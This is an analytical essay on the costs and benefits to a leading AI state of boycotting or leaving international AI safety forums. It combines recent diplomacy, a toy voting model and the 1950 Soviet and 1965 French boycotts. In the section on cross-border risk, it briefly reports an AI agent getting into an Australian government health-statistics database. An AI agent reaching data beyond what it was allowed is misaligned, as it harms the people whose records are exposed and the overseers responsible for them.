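# What a Leading AI State Gains and Loses by Staying Out of International AI Safety Forums

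## Forms of absence and the reasons given for them

Since 2023, governments have discussed common rules for artificial intelligence in a growing number of forums, including the United Nations, a series of summits, technical standards bodies and a network of government testing institutes. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of the states that spoke build no advanced models. The United States and China are the frontier AI states, meaning the states whose companies or agencies build the most capable AI models, so a safety rule that does not apply to them leaves out most of the activity it is meant to govern.

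The United States now often declines to take part in international AI safety forums, and China sometimes does. A forum here means any standing body, treaty conference or summit where states discuss or adopt common rules, binding or not. A leading AI state that stays out may lose its say over what the rules require. It may also keep its freedom to act and leave the others with rules that bind no state that matters.

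### Five ways of staying out

The most direct form of absence is a boycott, in which a state declines to attend a meeting it has every right to join. The United States did this in September 2025, when the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all members. A government's boycott evidently need not keep its companies from taking part. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the American government stayed away while Microsoft and Meta attended and spoke. Meta used the occasion to recommend the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to other countries.

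A state can also stay out less openly by sending officials too junior to negotiate or commit to anything. Outsiders find it hard to prove that the state is avoiding the forum on purpose, since a minister can always claim to be too busy to attend. The junior officials still listen and report home.

A state can also attend and then refuse to endorse the result, by withholding its signature or voting no. The United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in 2025, and China declined to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul in 2024. A single state's refusal may not change the result. In March 2025 the United States cast the only vote in the General Assembly against an International Day of Hope, which the Assembly created anyway.

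A state can also help negotiate a treaty and then decline to become a party, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court. The United States has told the assembly of the court's members that it expects others to respect that decision, but also that it objects to amendments that would widen the court's jurisdiction.

The last form of absence is withdrawal, the formal end of membership. Fox News reported that a single order by President Trump directed the United States to leave 66 international organisations. A state that boycotts a forum can return the next day, whereas a state that has withdrawn must apply or accede again.

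### The forums and their decision rules

How much a state's absence matters depends on how the forum makes decisions. Any participating state can block a text under a consensus rule, but under a majority rule the text needs only a set share of the votes, so the others can outvote a single state.

| Forum | How a text passes | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One vote per state; a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions. Many resolutions pass by consensus | No, apart from the UN's own budget and internal affairs |
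| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes, with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Its decisions can bind every UN member; its debates bind nobody |
| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | The host circulates a declaration and each state chooses whether to sign | No |
| Technical standards bodies, such as ISO | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No, until a law, a contract or a public tender cites the standard |
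| Network of government testing institutes | Members agree on joint tests and methods among themselves | No |

None of these forums can impose a rule on the United States or China against its will. Only the Security Council has the power to bind states, and both countries hold a veto there. So far the Council has only debated AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council's September 2026 meeting was its first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Some members doubt that the Council should go further. Russia argued in 2025 that the general topic of AI fits poorly with the Council's mandate and that Western states hold too many of the fifteen seats.

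Standards bodies differ from the other forums in two ways. Their standards are formally voluntary, but a company has to meet them to sell in a country whose law cites them. Also, the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, represents the United States in ISO, so a White House decision to stay away would not by itself leave the US seat empty. The network of testing institutes launched in San Francisco in 2024 without China as a member.

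The forum also partly determines which subjects are discussed. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, the Security Council debate of September 2025 covered military AI, while the General Assembly's dialogue the next day left it out. The United States spoke at the debate but skipped the dialogue, and so gave up the chance to speak there about economic and social questions.

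### The American case

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued against global governance of AI in three speeches over twelve months. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he told the UN Security Council in September 2025 (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and raises the danger of somebody using AI "for tyranny and conquest". He included "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold the technology back. Instead of common rules, he offered allies an export programme that would supply complete packages of secure American technology on which to build their own AI systems. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* interpreted the speech as notice that the UN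 would not dictate American policy.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios added that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also reports his complaint that the Global Dialogue and similar forums keep up "a general atmosphere of fear".

By September 2026 his emphasis had shifted. He told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, Associated Press). This is a narrower position than the one of 2025, since he tolerates dialogue but objects to where it might lead.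 The president was less careful that week, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Drift, the fear that a discussion forum will grow into a regulator, is a better argument for staying out than control, because the existing forums control nothing. American officials who make this argument can also cite some evidence. The UN advisory body that first proposed the dialogue wanted it to work towards a multilateral framework, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since gone further. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council in November 2026 for common baselines for frontier systems and a risk framework "backed by credible and independent oversight".

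The other main reason concerns rivals. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, objects to "burdensome regulations", vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in early June 2026 that the administration "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he left open the possibility of coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which officials were still discussing. Later that month, before a gathering of partner states in Washington, he again rejected a global framework and instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant a country's ability to contribute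 to future breakthroughs rather than ownership of every layer of its supply chain, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The argument about rivals is incomplete, because China's influence in a UN forum does not shrink when the United States leaves, and if anything it grows. Staying away reduces that influence only if it also makes the forum matter less. A leading state's presence lends legitimacy to whatever the others write, so a state that expects to dislike the text does better to stay away. American officials have come close to making this argument about other bodies. According to The Washington Times (2026), Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, said in February 2026 that Washington no longer funds the Human Rights Council because some of the worst abusers sit on it. Applying the same reasoning to AI forums is an inference, though a natural one.

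### The case for turning up

Opponents of this policy argue first that another country will take the absent state's place. CSIS describes a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. Three days after the American Action Plan was released, Beijing published its own plan, which treated the UN as the main venue for AI governance. According to CSIS, Beijing sees rules made by broad consensus as a way to dilute American influence. At the Security Council in September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, backed a central role for the UN, promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, and attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. A year later, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital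 hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity".

According to the same analysis, Washington's rejection substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance. The two claims are in tension, because if the dialogue matters little without the United States, leading it is only a modest gain for China. Both can hold only if the forum becomes important slowly, as governments with no AI industry of their own adopt training, vocabulary and eventually procurement rules from the countries that took part. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for AI. By the think tank's own account, China's heavy investment in standards bodies has so far brought mixed results.

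The other reply is that some risks cross borders whatever a government thinks of the UN. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September 2026 that no country can contain them alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed a cross-border case in which an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into an Australian government database of health statistics.

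The heads of two American AI companies sided with Bengio against their own government. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's systems. Both men run incumbents, so Kratsios's remark about entrenchment is a fair warning about their motives. It applies less well to a government like Sierra Leone's, whose foreign minister asked in 2025 for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do to everyone else, according to the UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

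A risk that crosses borders calls for coordination between the states concerned, but that coordination does not have to happen in a forum of 193 members. Helberg's list of harms worth discussing with partners overlaps with Bengio's. The disagreement is partly about danger and partly about venue, and a state could accept the whole argument about shared risk and still skip the Global Dialogue.

### A selective participant

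The United States is less absolute in practice than in its speeches. Kratsios delivered his rejections from inside the forums, twice in the Security Council and once in New Delhi as head of the American delegation. The United States did not force a vote on the General Assembly resolution that created the dialogue and the scientific panel, which passed by consensus in August 2025, but it boycotted the launch a month later. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) calls the administration isolated in its position, though its attendance was fairly good.

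Waltz (2026), in *Reforming the UN*, gave the Senate something close to a rule for choosing where to engage. He said the United States will engage with the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization because their "rules and standards directly affect Americans, their jobs, and their security". It will block what he called "ideological forays" elsewhere, such as a carbon charge on shipping that Washington had stopped the previous October. Blocking is also a form of taking part. By this rule, the administration participates when a text would have practical effects and stays away when it expects only words. Its boycott of the Global Dialogue would then imply that it considers the dialogue harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings about centralised control.

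The policy is also recent. The first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

### The text nobody sees

It is hard to establish whether the United States loses anything through these absences, because nobody can observe the text that states would have written had it stayed. If the Global Dialogue produces a weak document, the reason may be American absence or the difficulty of getting 193 governments to agree. CSIS used the phrase "minimum common denominator" for the resolution that set up the dialogue, which the United States had not blocked.

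Governments are also more likely to skip forums where they expect to lose, and the resulting text might have displeased them even if they had sent their best negotiators. Simply comparing the forums a state attends with those it skips therefore makes absence look more harmful than it is. It is just as easy to underestimate the effect of absence. Drafters who hope to bring an absent state back may soften a text in advance, which gives the state much of what it wanted without attending. An observer who sees the mild text may then wrongly conclude that the state's absence made no difference.

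The remaining way to study absence is to compare the same forum before and after a state leaves, a draft from before a walkout with the text that passed after it, or two similar treaties of which a great power joined only one. The Soviet Union left the Security Council in January 1950 and returned in August. Few episodes in diplomacy come closer to an experiment, because the voting rule stayed the same throughout. But the Soviet absence was not the only change, since the Korean War broke out in late June, about five weeks before the Soviet delegate came back.

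## A simple model of how one missing state changes a rule

The model below is only an illustration with made-up numbers. It traces how one state's absence changes the outcome of a vote, then the text, and then the text's effect in the world. An invented example lets us vary the absence while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible with historical cases. The model's predictions are still specific enough that those cases could contradict them. Political scientists developed most of its parts separately, while studying fisheries, trade and pollution.

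### Seven states and a scale of strictness

Seven states negotiate one common rule. Its strictness is how much it demands of the states it binds, on a scale that starts at 0, meaning no rule. The states prefer levels of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The leading state prefers 2 and hosts 75% of the regulated activity, while the other six share the remaining 25%. Each state judges a rule by how far it is from the state's preferred level, so a rule two points too strict is as bad as one two points too lenient.

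The model puts the leading state at the lenient end, which fits what American officials have said about AI rules since 2025. If the leading state wanted the strictest rule instead, some of the results would reverse, because its departure would make the rule more lenient.

The usual terms for the leading state's choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A member who is unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman used "true exits" to mean departures from private goods rather than public ones. A customer who changes supplier no longer has to deal with the old product, but a state that leaves talks on a shared danger is still affected by the danger and by whatever the talks produce.

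### Majority rule

Under majority rule, the text tends to settle at the level the middle state prefers, because a majority would choose that level over any stricter or milder one. With all seven states present, the middle preference is 6. Without the leading state, the middle lies between 6 and 7, so its absence moves the text by at most one point. A tiny state with the same views would change the text just as much by leaving, because each state has one vote regardless of how much activity it has.

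One vote matters more when the count is close. Suppose the draft stands at 7 and a delegate moves to lower it to 6. With every state present, the motion passes four to three. Without the leading state, the vote is tied at three to three and the motion fails. The leading state loses more by being absent if it would have held a veto.

In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used similar reasoning to advise the founders of international organisations. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven join, they adopt the rule the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they adopt the rule the third prefers, which is much stricter. Downs and his co-authors therefore expected a trade-off between breadth and depth,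 in which organisations that start small end up demanding more of their members.

Governments decide by majority vote less often than their written procedures provide for. In a count of decision rules in environmental agreements, reproduced by Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal rules but 79% of the rules that states used in practice. Gilligan adds that a state that loses an international vote can refuse to sign. In the model, the text would then stay at 6 but cover only a quarter of the activity.

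### Consensus

Under the consensus rule, each state compares the text with having no rule. The leading state prefers 2, which is two points above no rule, so it accepts anything up to 4, which is two points stricter than it prefers. Likewise, every state accepts a text up to twice its preferred level. The ceiling is 4 when the leading state participates. When it leaves, the most reluctant participant is the state that prefers 4, so the ceiling rises to 8.

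In 1980, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that where all significant parties must agree, they will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In 1998 he narrowed the law to pivotal states, those whose support a text needs to pass or take effect. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States.

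A stricter text does not necessarily have more effect. A rough measure of a rule's effect is its strictness multiplied by its coverage, which is the share of the regulated activity that takes place in states bound by the rule. With all seven states, the effect is 4 × 1.00 = 4. Without the leading state, the text can be twice as strict, but its effect is at most 8 × 0.25 = 2, or half as much.

That result depends heavily on the 75% share. If the leading state held 40% of the activity, the other six could reach 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 and would do better without it. The break-even share is 50%. The multiplication also treats every unit of activity as equally dangerous. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, a rule that misses the largest developers may achieve less than calculated.

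Finus and Maus reached a compatible result in *Modesty May Pay*, using a fuller model of environmental treaties. In their model, modest targets can attract more participants and make a treaty more successful, though it still falls short of the best possible outcome.

A rule can also be too modest. The figure of 4 assumes that the others get the leading state to accept the strictest rule it will. If the leading state could credibly offer them 2 or nothing, all six would take 2, and the effect would be 2 × 1.00 = 2, no more than the six could achieve alone at their ceiling.

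Hovi and Sprinz show that even the order of voting can decide who gets their way. Suppose the delegates vote on a text at 2 and, if it fails, on a text just under 4. The others can safely reject the first text because they know the leading state will prefer the second to nothing. If the order is reversed, the leading state can reject the stricter text and wait for the vote on the text at 2.

The analysis so far assumes that no rule exists yet. If a rule at 5 is already in force and only consensus can change it, the states at 6 and above will block any cut and the states at 4 and 5 will block any increase, so the leading state's attendance makes no difference. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the 1990 UN sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions at the start, but afterwards any permanent member could veto their removal. A state that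 dislikes a rule therefore has most to lose by missing the meeting that adopts it.

### Different rules for different states

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises only when every member must adopt the same level. He gives an example with five states that pollute a common resource. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each, lowers the total to about 2.18. If the four leave the fifth out, the total rises to about 3.47. Part of the increase comes from the four members, whose combined emissions rise from about 0.84 to 1.47. They cut less because the fifth state no longer gives them anything in return.

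In the seven-state example, this would mean a limit of 4 for the leading state and up to 8 for the other six. The effect could reach 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, more than under either the common rule or the rule without the leading state. But the six would have to accept a treaty that is easiest on the state with the most activity, which would be hard to accept if their companies compete with that state's.

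The fifth state in Gilligan's example would be better off outside the treaty, because it would benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a refusal by any invited state stops the treaty and sends everyone back to bargaining. Few real treaties work this way, and a leading state that expects the others to go ahead without it has good reason to stay out.

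Later evidence gives more support for the trade-off. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge found that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade between members as their membership grew. A working-paper version links this to both bodies' practice of deciding by consensus, and adds that the trade-off can appear over time even if the founders never faced it. This gives general support to the model's consensus step, but it is weak evidence about the absence of one large state, because both bodies grew as many states joined separately.

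### When the remaining states hold back

In the model so far, the six remaining states want the same things whether or not the leading state takes part, which is probably wrong. A government whose companies must obey a rule that foreign competitors escape will worry about losing business. It may also fear clashing with a powerful state that stayed out.

Suppose each of the six lowers its preferred level by 2, so that they now want 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The most reluctant of them now wants the same level the leading state did, so the ceiling falls back to 4. The effect is then at most 4 × 0.25 = 1, a quarter of what the seven could achieve together. The drop of 2 is arbitrary. If each state lowered its preferred level by only 1, the ceiling would be 6 and the effect at most 1.5.

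In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber describes a related kind of power, which he calls "go-it-alone power." States have it when they would benefit from an arrangement even if their partners opted out. The partners may then join despite having been better off before the arrangement existed, because they can no longer return to that earlier situation. Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and the North American trade agreement NAFTA.

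The leading state in the model has similar power over the others without an arrangement of its own. Its refusal removes the option of a common rule, so the others must choose between a rule for themselves alone and no rule. Gruber, in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, expects participants who are "least unhappy" without an institution to have the most weight. The leading state is only 2 points from its ideal when there is no rule, while the others started between 4 and 9 points from theirs.

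### Winning the absentee back

Members who care more about a rule's effect than its strictness have a reason to approach the absentee again. Alone, they can achieve an effect of at most 2. If they cut the text from 8 to 4 and the leading state joins, the effect doubles. After the defensive weakening, their effect alone is only 1, so even a text at 2, the level the leading state prefers, would double the effect if it joined. The more nervous the members are, the more they should be willing to concede. A leading state could therefore get a better text by staying out than by attending, if the others want it in and believe it will stay away without concessions.

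Erik Voeten analysed this kind of leverage in a 2001 article on the Security Council. A superpower that can act without the Council's approval has an outside option, something else it can do if the talks fail. Other permanent members may then accept a resolution they dislike, because the alternative is action they have no say in. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas apply similar reasoning to withdrawals. They describe exit as a negotiation strategy in a post for Cambridge University Press, and as "costly negotiation" in the subtitle of their book, quoted in their 2026 brief for United Nations University.

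Members can also give up on the absent state joining. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) predicts that any restored or new international order will come from middle powers, regional institutions, networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations. In the model, a group of middle powers can easily agree on a strict text once it stops hoping for the leading state's signature, but that text would not cover the leading state.

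A theory that allows both stricter and weaker texts would explain any outcome, so the predictions need conditions.

| Prediction | When to expect it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost vote | The vote is close, or the absent state has a veto | A decision passes that the state's vote or veto would have stopped |
| Stricter text | Consensus rule, no earlier rule, and members no longer expect the absentee to join | Clauses that the state had resisted return after it leaves |
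| Defensive weakening | Members compete with the absentee or fear a clash with it | Members reduce their own obligations even when they see no chance of its return |
| Rewriting to win the absentee back | Members need its activity or money and think it might join | The changes answer objections that the absentee has made |

The two kinds of weakening will often be hard to tell apart, because a milder rule both protects the members and appeals to the absent state. The timing of the change and the drafters' stated reasons can help distinguish them.

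### What the model omits

A delegation in the model can only vote or withhold its consent, but real delegates also persuade. If the leading state persuaded the state at 6 to prefer 5, the middle preference among the seven would fall from 6 to 5, so persuading that one state would matter at least as much as the leading state's own vote.

The model also leaves out expertise. Hirschman (1980) argued in a follow-up essay that voice matters most when people want a problem solved before anyone knows how to solve it. In his example, day care for small children, complaints give the provider "rich and detailed" information, whereas a silent departure gives almost none. AI safety is similar, because its methods are imperfect and much of the practical knowledge is inside a few companies. Without the leading state's experts, a rule might be badly designed, but the model can't show this because its rules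 differ only in strictness.

Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people with few ways out are often driven to organise and speak up, which conveys information as well as discontent. A state that keeps the option to leave may put less work into arguing its case. Schoppa is replying to some theorists who go further than this model and conclude that all influence comes from being able to leave with little loss.

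Reputation can matter even when a rule's text stays the same. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson explains that powerful states often pursue coercive policies through bodies like the Security Council because doing so informs foreign leaders and their publics about the state's intentions, which affects how much support it receives. An absent state gives up this way of reassuring others.

The model also covers a single negotiation, while governments deal with one another for decades, trade concessions across subjects, and remember who attended. A state's threat to stay away may win less the second time if the others have learned to manage without that state or have noticed that it always comes back.

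## Voting rules: the Soviet walkout of 1950 and the French empty chair of 1965

In 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the UN Security Council, and the other members used its absence to back a war against a Soviet ally. When France boycotted the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1965, the other five governments passed nothing of importance until it returned. The voting rules explain much of the difference, because they allowed the Security Council to act without the missing state but prevented the Council of Ministers from doing so for most of the boycott.

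### The Soviet boycott and the Korean War

The Soviet Union objected to who held China's permanent seat on the Security Council. The Communists had won the civil war in 1949, but the defeated Nationalist government, now on Taiwan, still held the seat. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out when the Nationalist delegate took the chair, and called the session "a parody of a meeting", according to Time's *Dear Mr. Secretary General*, published that summer. After the Council refused to expel the Nationalists, Malik announced that his government would not recognise any decision in which their delegate took part, and he stopped attending.

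The UN Security Council then had eleven members. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, any decision that was not about procedure needed seven votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a Soviet vote against would have defeated it. On 25 June 1950 North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea. The Council passed resolution 82 the same day and resolution 84, which put an American in command of the defence, less than two weeks later.

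| Resolution | Date | Vote | What the Council decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 25 June | 9–0, Yugoslavia abstaining | Found a breach of the peace, called for a ceasefire and a North Korean withdrawal to the 38th parallel, and asked all UN members to help and to give North Korea no aid |
| 83 | 27 June | 7–1, Yugoslavia against, Egypt and India not voting | Recommended that members give South Korea whatever help it needed to repel the attack |
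| 84 | 7 July | 7–0, Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining | Recommended a unified command under the United States, asked Washington to name the commander, and authorised the use of the UN flag |

Resolution 83 (1950) passed with exactly the seven votes it needed. The UN Security Council's voting record lists China among the seven, though this was the Nationalist vote that Moscow considered worthless. If Malik had attended and voted against the resolution without a veto, it would still have passed by seven to two. By staying away, the Soviet Union lost the chance to use its veto, which is the kind of absence that harms the absent state in the seven-state model.

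Malik came back on 1 August, when the Soviet Union began its month as president of the Council. He used the chair to reopen the Chinese question, and Ecuador's delegate told the UN Security Council that four of its rules of procedure had been violated since that date. On 6 September Malik vetoed an American draft condemning North Korea's continued defiance, although nine members voted for it. The war, the Council and the voting rule were the same as in June, so the veto is good evidence of what the Soviet Union had lost by his absence. His return did not undo the earlier resolutions, because the United States could veto their repeal.

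The Soviet Union also made more progress on its original complaint by attending. On 29 September the Council voted seven to three, with one abstention, to invite the People's Republic of China to its meetings on a complaint about Taiwan. The Nationalist delegate argued that his vote against was a veto. The Council's British president ruled that an invitation was a procedural matter, to which no veto applies, and nobody voted to overrule him. The invitation was much less than a seat, but it was more than seven months of boycott had achieved.

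Meanwhile, other governments looked for a way around the restored veto. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, when a veto keeps the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any seven members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, could call an emergency session of the Assembly at 24 hours' notice.

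The Assembly can only recommend action, but the Council had also only recommended action in resolutions 83 and 84, so the Assembly could now do much of what the Council had done that summer. In February 1951, after another Soviet veto, the Assembly found that Communist China had engaged in aggression in Korea. Britain and France had co-sponsored Uniting for Peace, but other states used it against them in 1956 after the two countries vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis.

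### Can an absent member concur?

The Soviet government maintained that the Korean resolutions were void. *The Veto and the Charter*, McDougal and Gardner's 1951 defence of the resolutions, quotes the Soviet cable of 29 June 1950. In it, the government argued that the required concurring votes were missing because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and what it considered the real China, had been absent. It also counted only six valid votes for resolution 83.

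The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's voting practice, summarises the other delegates' reply. They said an absence was not a vote against, the Council already treated it like an abstention, and every permanent member present had concurred. They added that only a Council vote could settle who represented China.

The Council had precedents for acting without the Soviet Union in 1950. Between 1946 and 1954 it adopted 64 apparently non-procedural decisions while at least one permanent member abstained, and all five permanent members had at some point accepted that this was allowed. The Soviet delegate had also stayed away in 1946, during a dispute over Iran, and the Council had carried on without him. That precedent was weaker, because some members had defended the decisions of 1946 as procedural. Moscow should still have seen from it that staying away might not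 stop the Council from acting.

The legal scholar Leo Gross nevertheless thought the resolutions were invalid, because he distinguished absence from abstention. He called abstention "a manifestation of consent in disguise", since the member is in the room and lets the text pass, but held that a member that has walked out has consented to nothing. On his reading, any permanent member could paralyse the Council by staying away. McDougal and Gardner found this astonishing and replied that a treaty's words have no fixed meaning apart from its purposes and the circumstances in which people apply it.

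They were hardly neutral, since they wrote during the war and said that the free world had "too much at stake" to leave the matter in doubt. Gross's reading of the text was more natural, but it would have made a boycott more powerful than the veto. A permanent member could have blocked every substantive decision at once by staying away, instead of having to veto texts one at a time in public.

Practice went against him, as more than fifty governments supported the Korean resolutions and the unified command kept operating under them. Two decades later, South Africa challenged a resolution on which two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) upheld the practice of adopting resolutions despite a permanent member's voluntary abstention. The judges did not have to decide whether absence has the same effect, and no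 permanent member has since tested that question with a boycott of comparable length.

### Stalin's explanation

The usual view is that the boycott was a blunder. One of the first to suggest this to Stalin was an ally, the Czechoslovak president Klement Gottwald, who asked why the Soviet Union had missed the vote. Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, dated 27 August, gave four reasons for leaving the Council:

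- to show solidarity with the new China;
- to expose the folly of American policy on the Chinese seat;
- to make the Council's decisions illegitimate, because two great powers were absent;
- to give the American government "a free hand" to commit more foolishness in public.

He wrote that all four aims had been achieved. In his view, the United States was losing prestige in Korea and had turned its attention away from Europe. If China joined the fighting too, he argued, the United States would overextend itself and a third world war would be put off.

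Historians disagree about how far to believe him, and *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* presents two opposing readings of the letter. Donggil Kim takes it largely at face value and concludes that Stalin wanted the United States to become entangled. He points out that North Korea was still winning in late August, so Stalin had little need to make excuses. William Stueck sees an attempt to reassure a nervous ally. In April 1950 Stalin had told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that American intervention was unlikely and that victory had to be quick, which suggests that he hoped to keep the Americans out. By August the United States was also rearming and pressing its European allies to do the same, which Stalin can hardly have wanted.

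Stueck's argument is stronger. Gottwald's question gave Stalin a reason to justify himself however the war was going, and according to Stueck, Stalin had rejected his top aides' advice to return in June. The timing of the walkout also counts against the fourth reason, the plan to trap the Americans in Korea. Malik left in January, but most accounts say Stalin approved the invasion in April, so such a plan can explain at most why the Soviets stayed away in June. Stalin's letter obscures this sequence by dating the withdrawal to 27 June.

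The Soviet Union chose not to return, however. The UN Secretary-General had sent out the text of resolution 82 by telegram (Lie 1950), and a Russian translation dated 26 June went to Stalin and six of his colleagues, so they knew before the vote on resolution 83 that the Council was acting without them. Stueck suggests that Stalin may have feared a direct confrontation with the United States, or wanted to show that the UN was powerless even without a Soviet delegate.

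A Soviet veto would probably not have kept the Americans out of Korea, because President Truman had ordered air and naval support for the South before the Council voted on 27 June. But it would have denied him the UN flag and a UN mandate for the unified command, which made it easier for other countries to send troops. Stalin evidently came to value the flag and the mandate, because he told Gottwald that Malik had returned partly to stop Washington from using the Council's flag as "a smokescreen for its aggression". By the time he said this, the Americans had been entitled to fly the flag for seven weeks. Even if Stalin planned the whole affair and judged it worthwhile, he still gave up his veto over the UN's part in the war.

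### France leaves its chair empty

The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, had six members in 1965. Its Council of Ministers still needed unanimity for most of its most important decisions. Under the founding Treaty of Rome, majority voting was due to extend on 1 January 1966 to matters such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A majority required 12 of the 17 votes, according to *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. The five other members had 13 votes between them, so from January they could outvote France on these matters.

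The quarrel began over the common farm fund, for which France wanted a lasting arrangement. The Commission, which proposes the Community's laws, had tied that arrangement to two ideas President Charles de Gaulle disliked: a Community budget financed from import duties, and more power over that budget for the European assembly. The ministers missed their deadline on the night of 30 June 1965, and on 6 July de Gaulle recalled the French representation from the Council.

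In September, de Gaulle widened his complaint. CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (9 September 1965)* (2012) records his objection that the Commission would become a financial power with as much as four billion dollars. He also warned that majority voting would let the other members overrule France on any economic matter and reopen what it had won for its farmers. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, argues that de Gaulle had aimed to stop majority voting from the start and that the farm dispute was a welcome pretext. Ludlow (1999), in *Challenging French leadership in Europe*, puts less weight on the constitutional question and traces the crisis to a struggle over the Community's programme and who should lead it.

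For the rest of 1965, the law favoured France. Under the Treaty of Rome, abstentions did not prevent unanimity, but only if the abstaining members were present or represented. France was neither, so its absence blocked any decision that required unanimity. The UN Charter had no such wording about presence, and the Security Council had decided that it could act without the Soviet Union.

The other five members, who became known as the Five, kept meeting. On 13 July they convened as the Council and declared the session valid. They handled routine business, and France approved their decisions in writing, but they avoided major issues. The Community adopted significantly fewer laws than usual during those months, according to *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024).

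From 1 January 1966 the Five could have used their 13 votes to outvote France, but they did not. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission, later wrote that outvoting France and then suing it for disobeying would have been "conceivable, but absurd", because the Community would have broken up. The EEC could not itself enforce a law in a country whose government rejected that law. The common market would also have been worth much less to the others without France, one of its largest economies and the main advocate of its farm policy.

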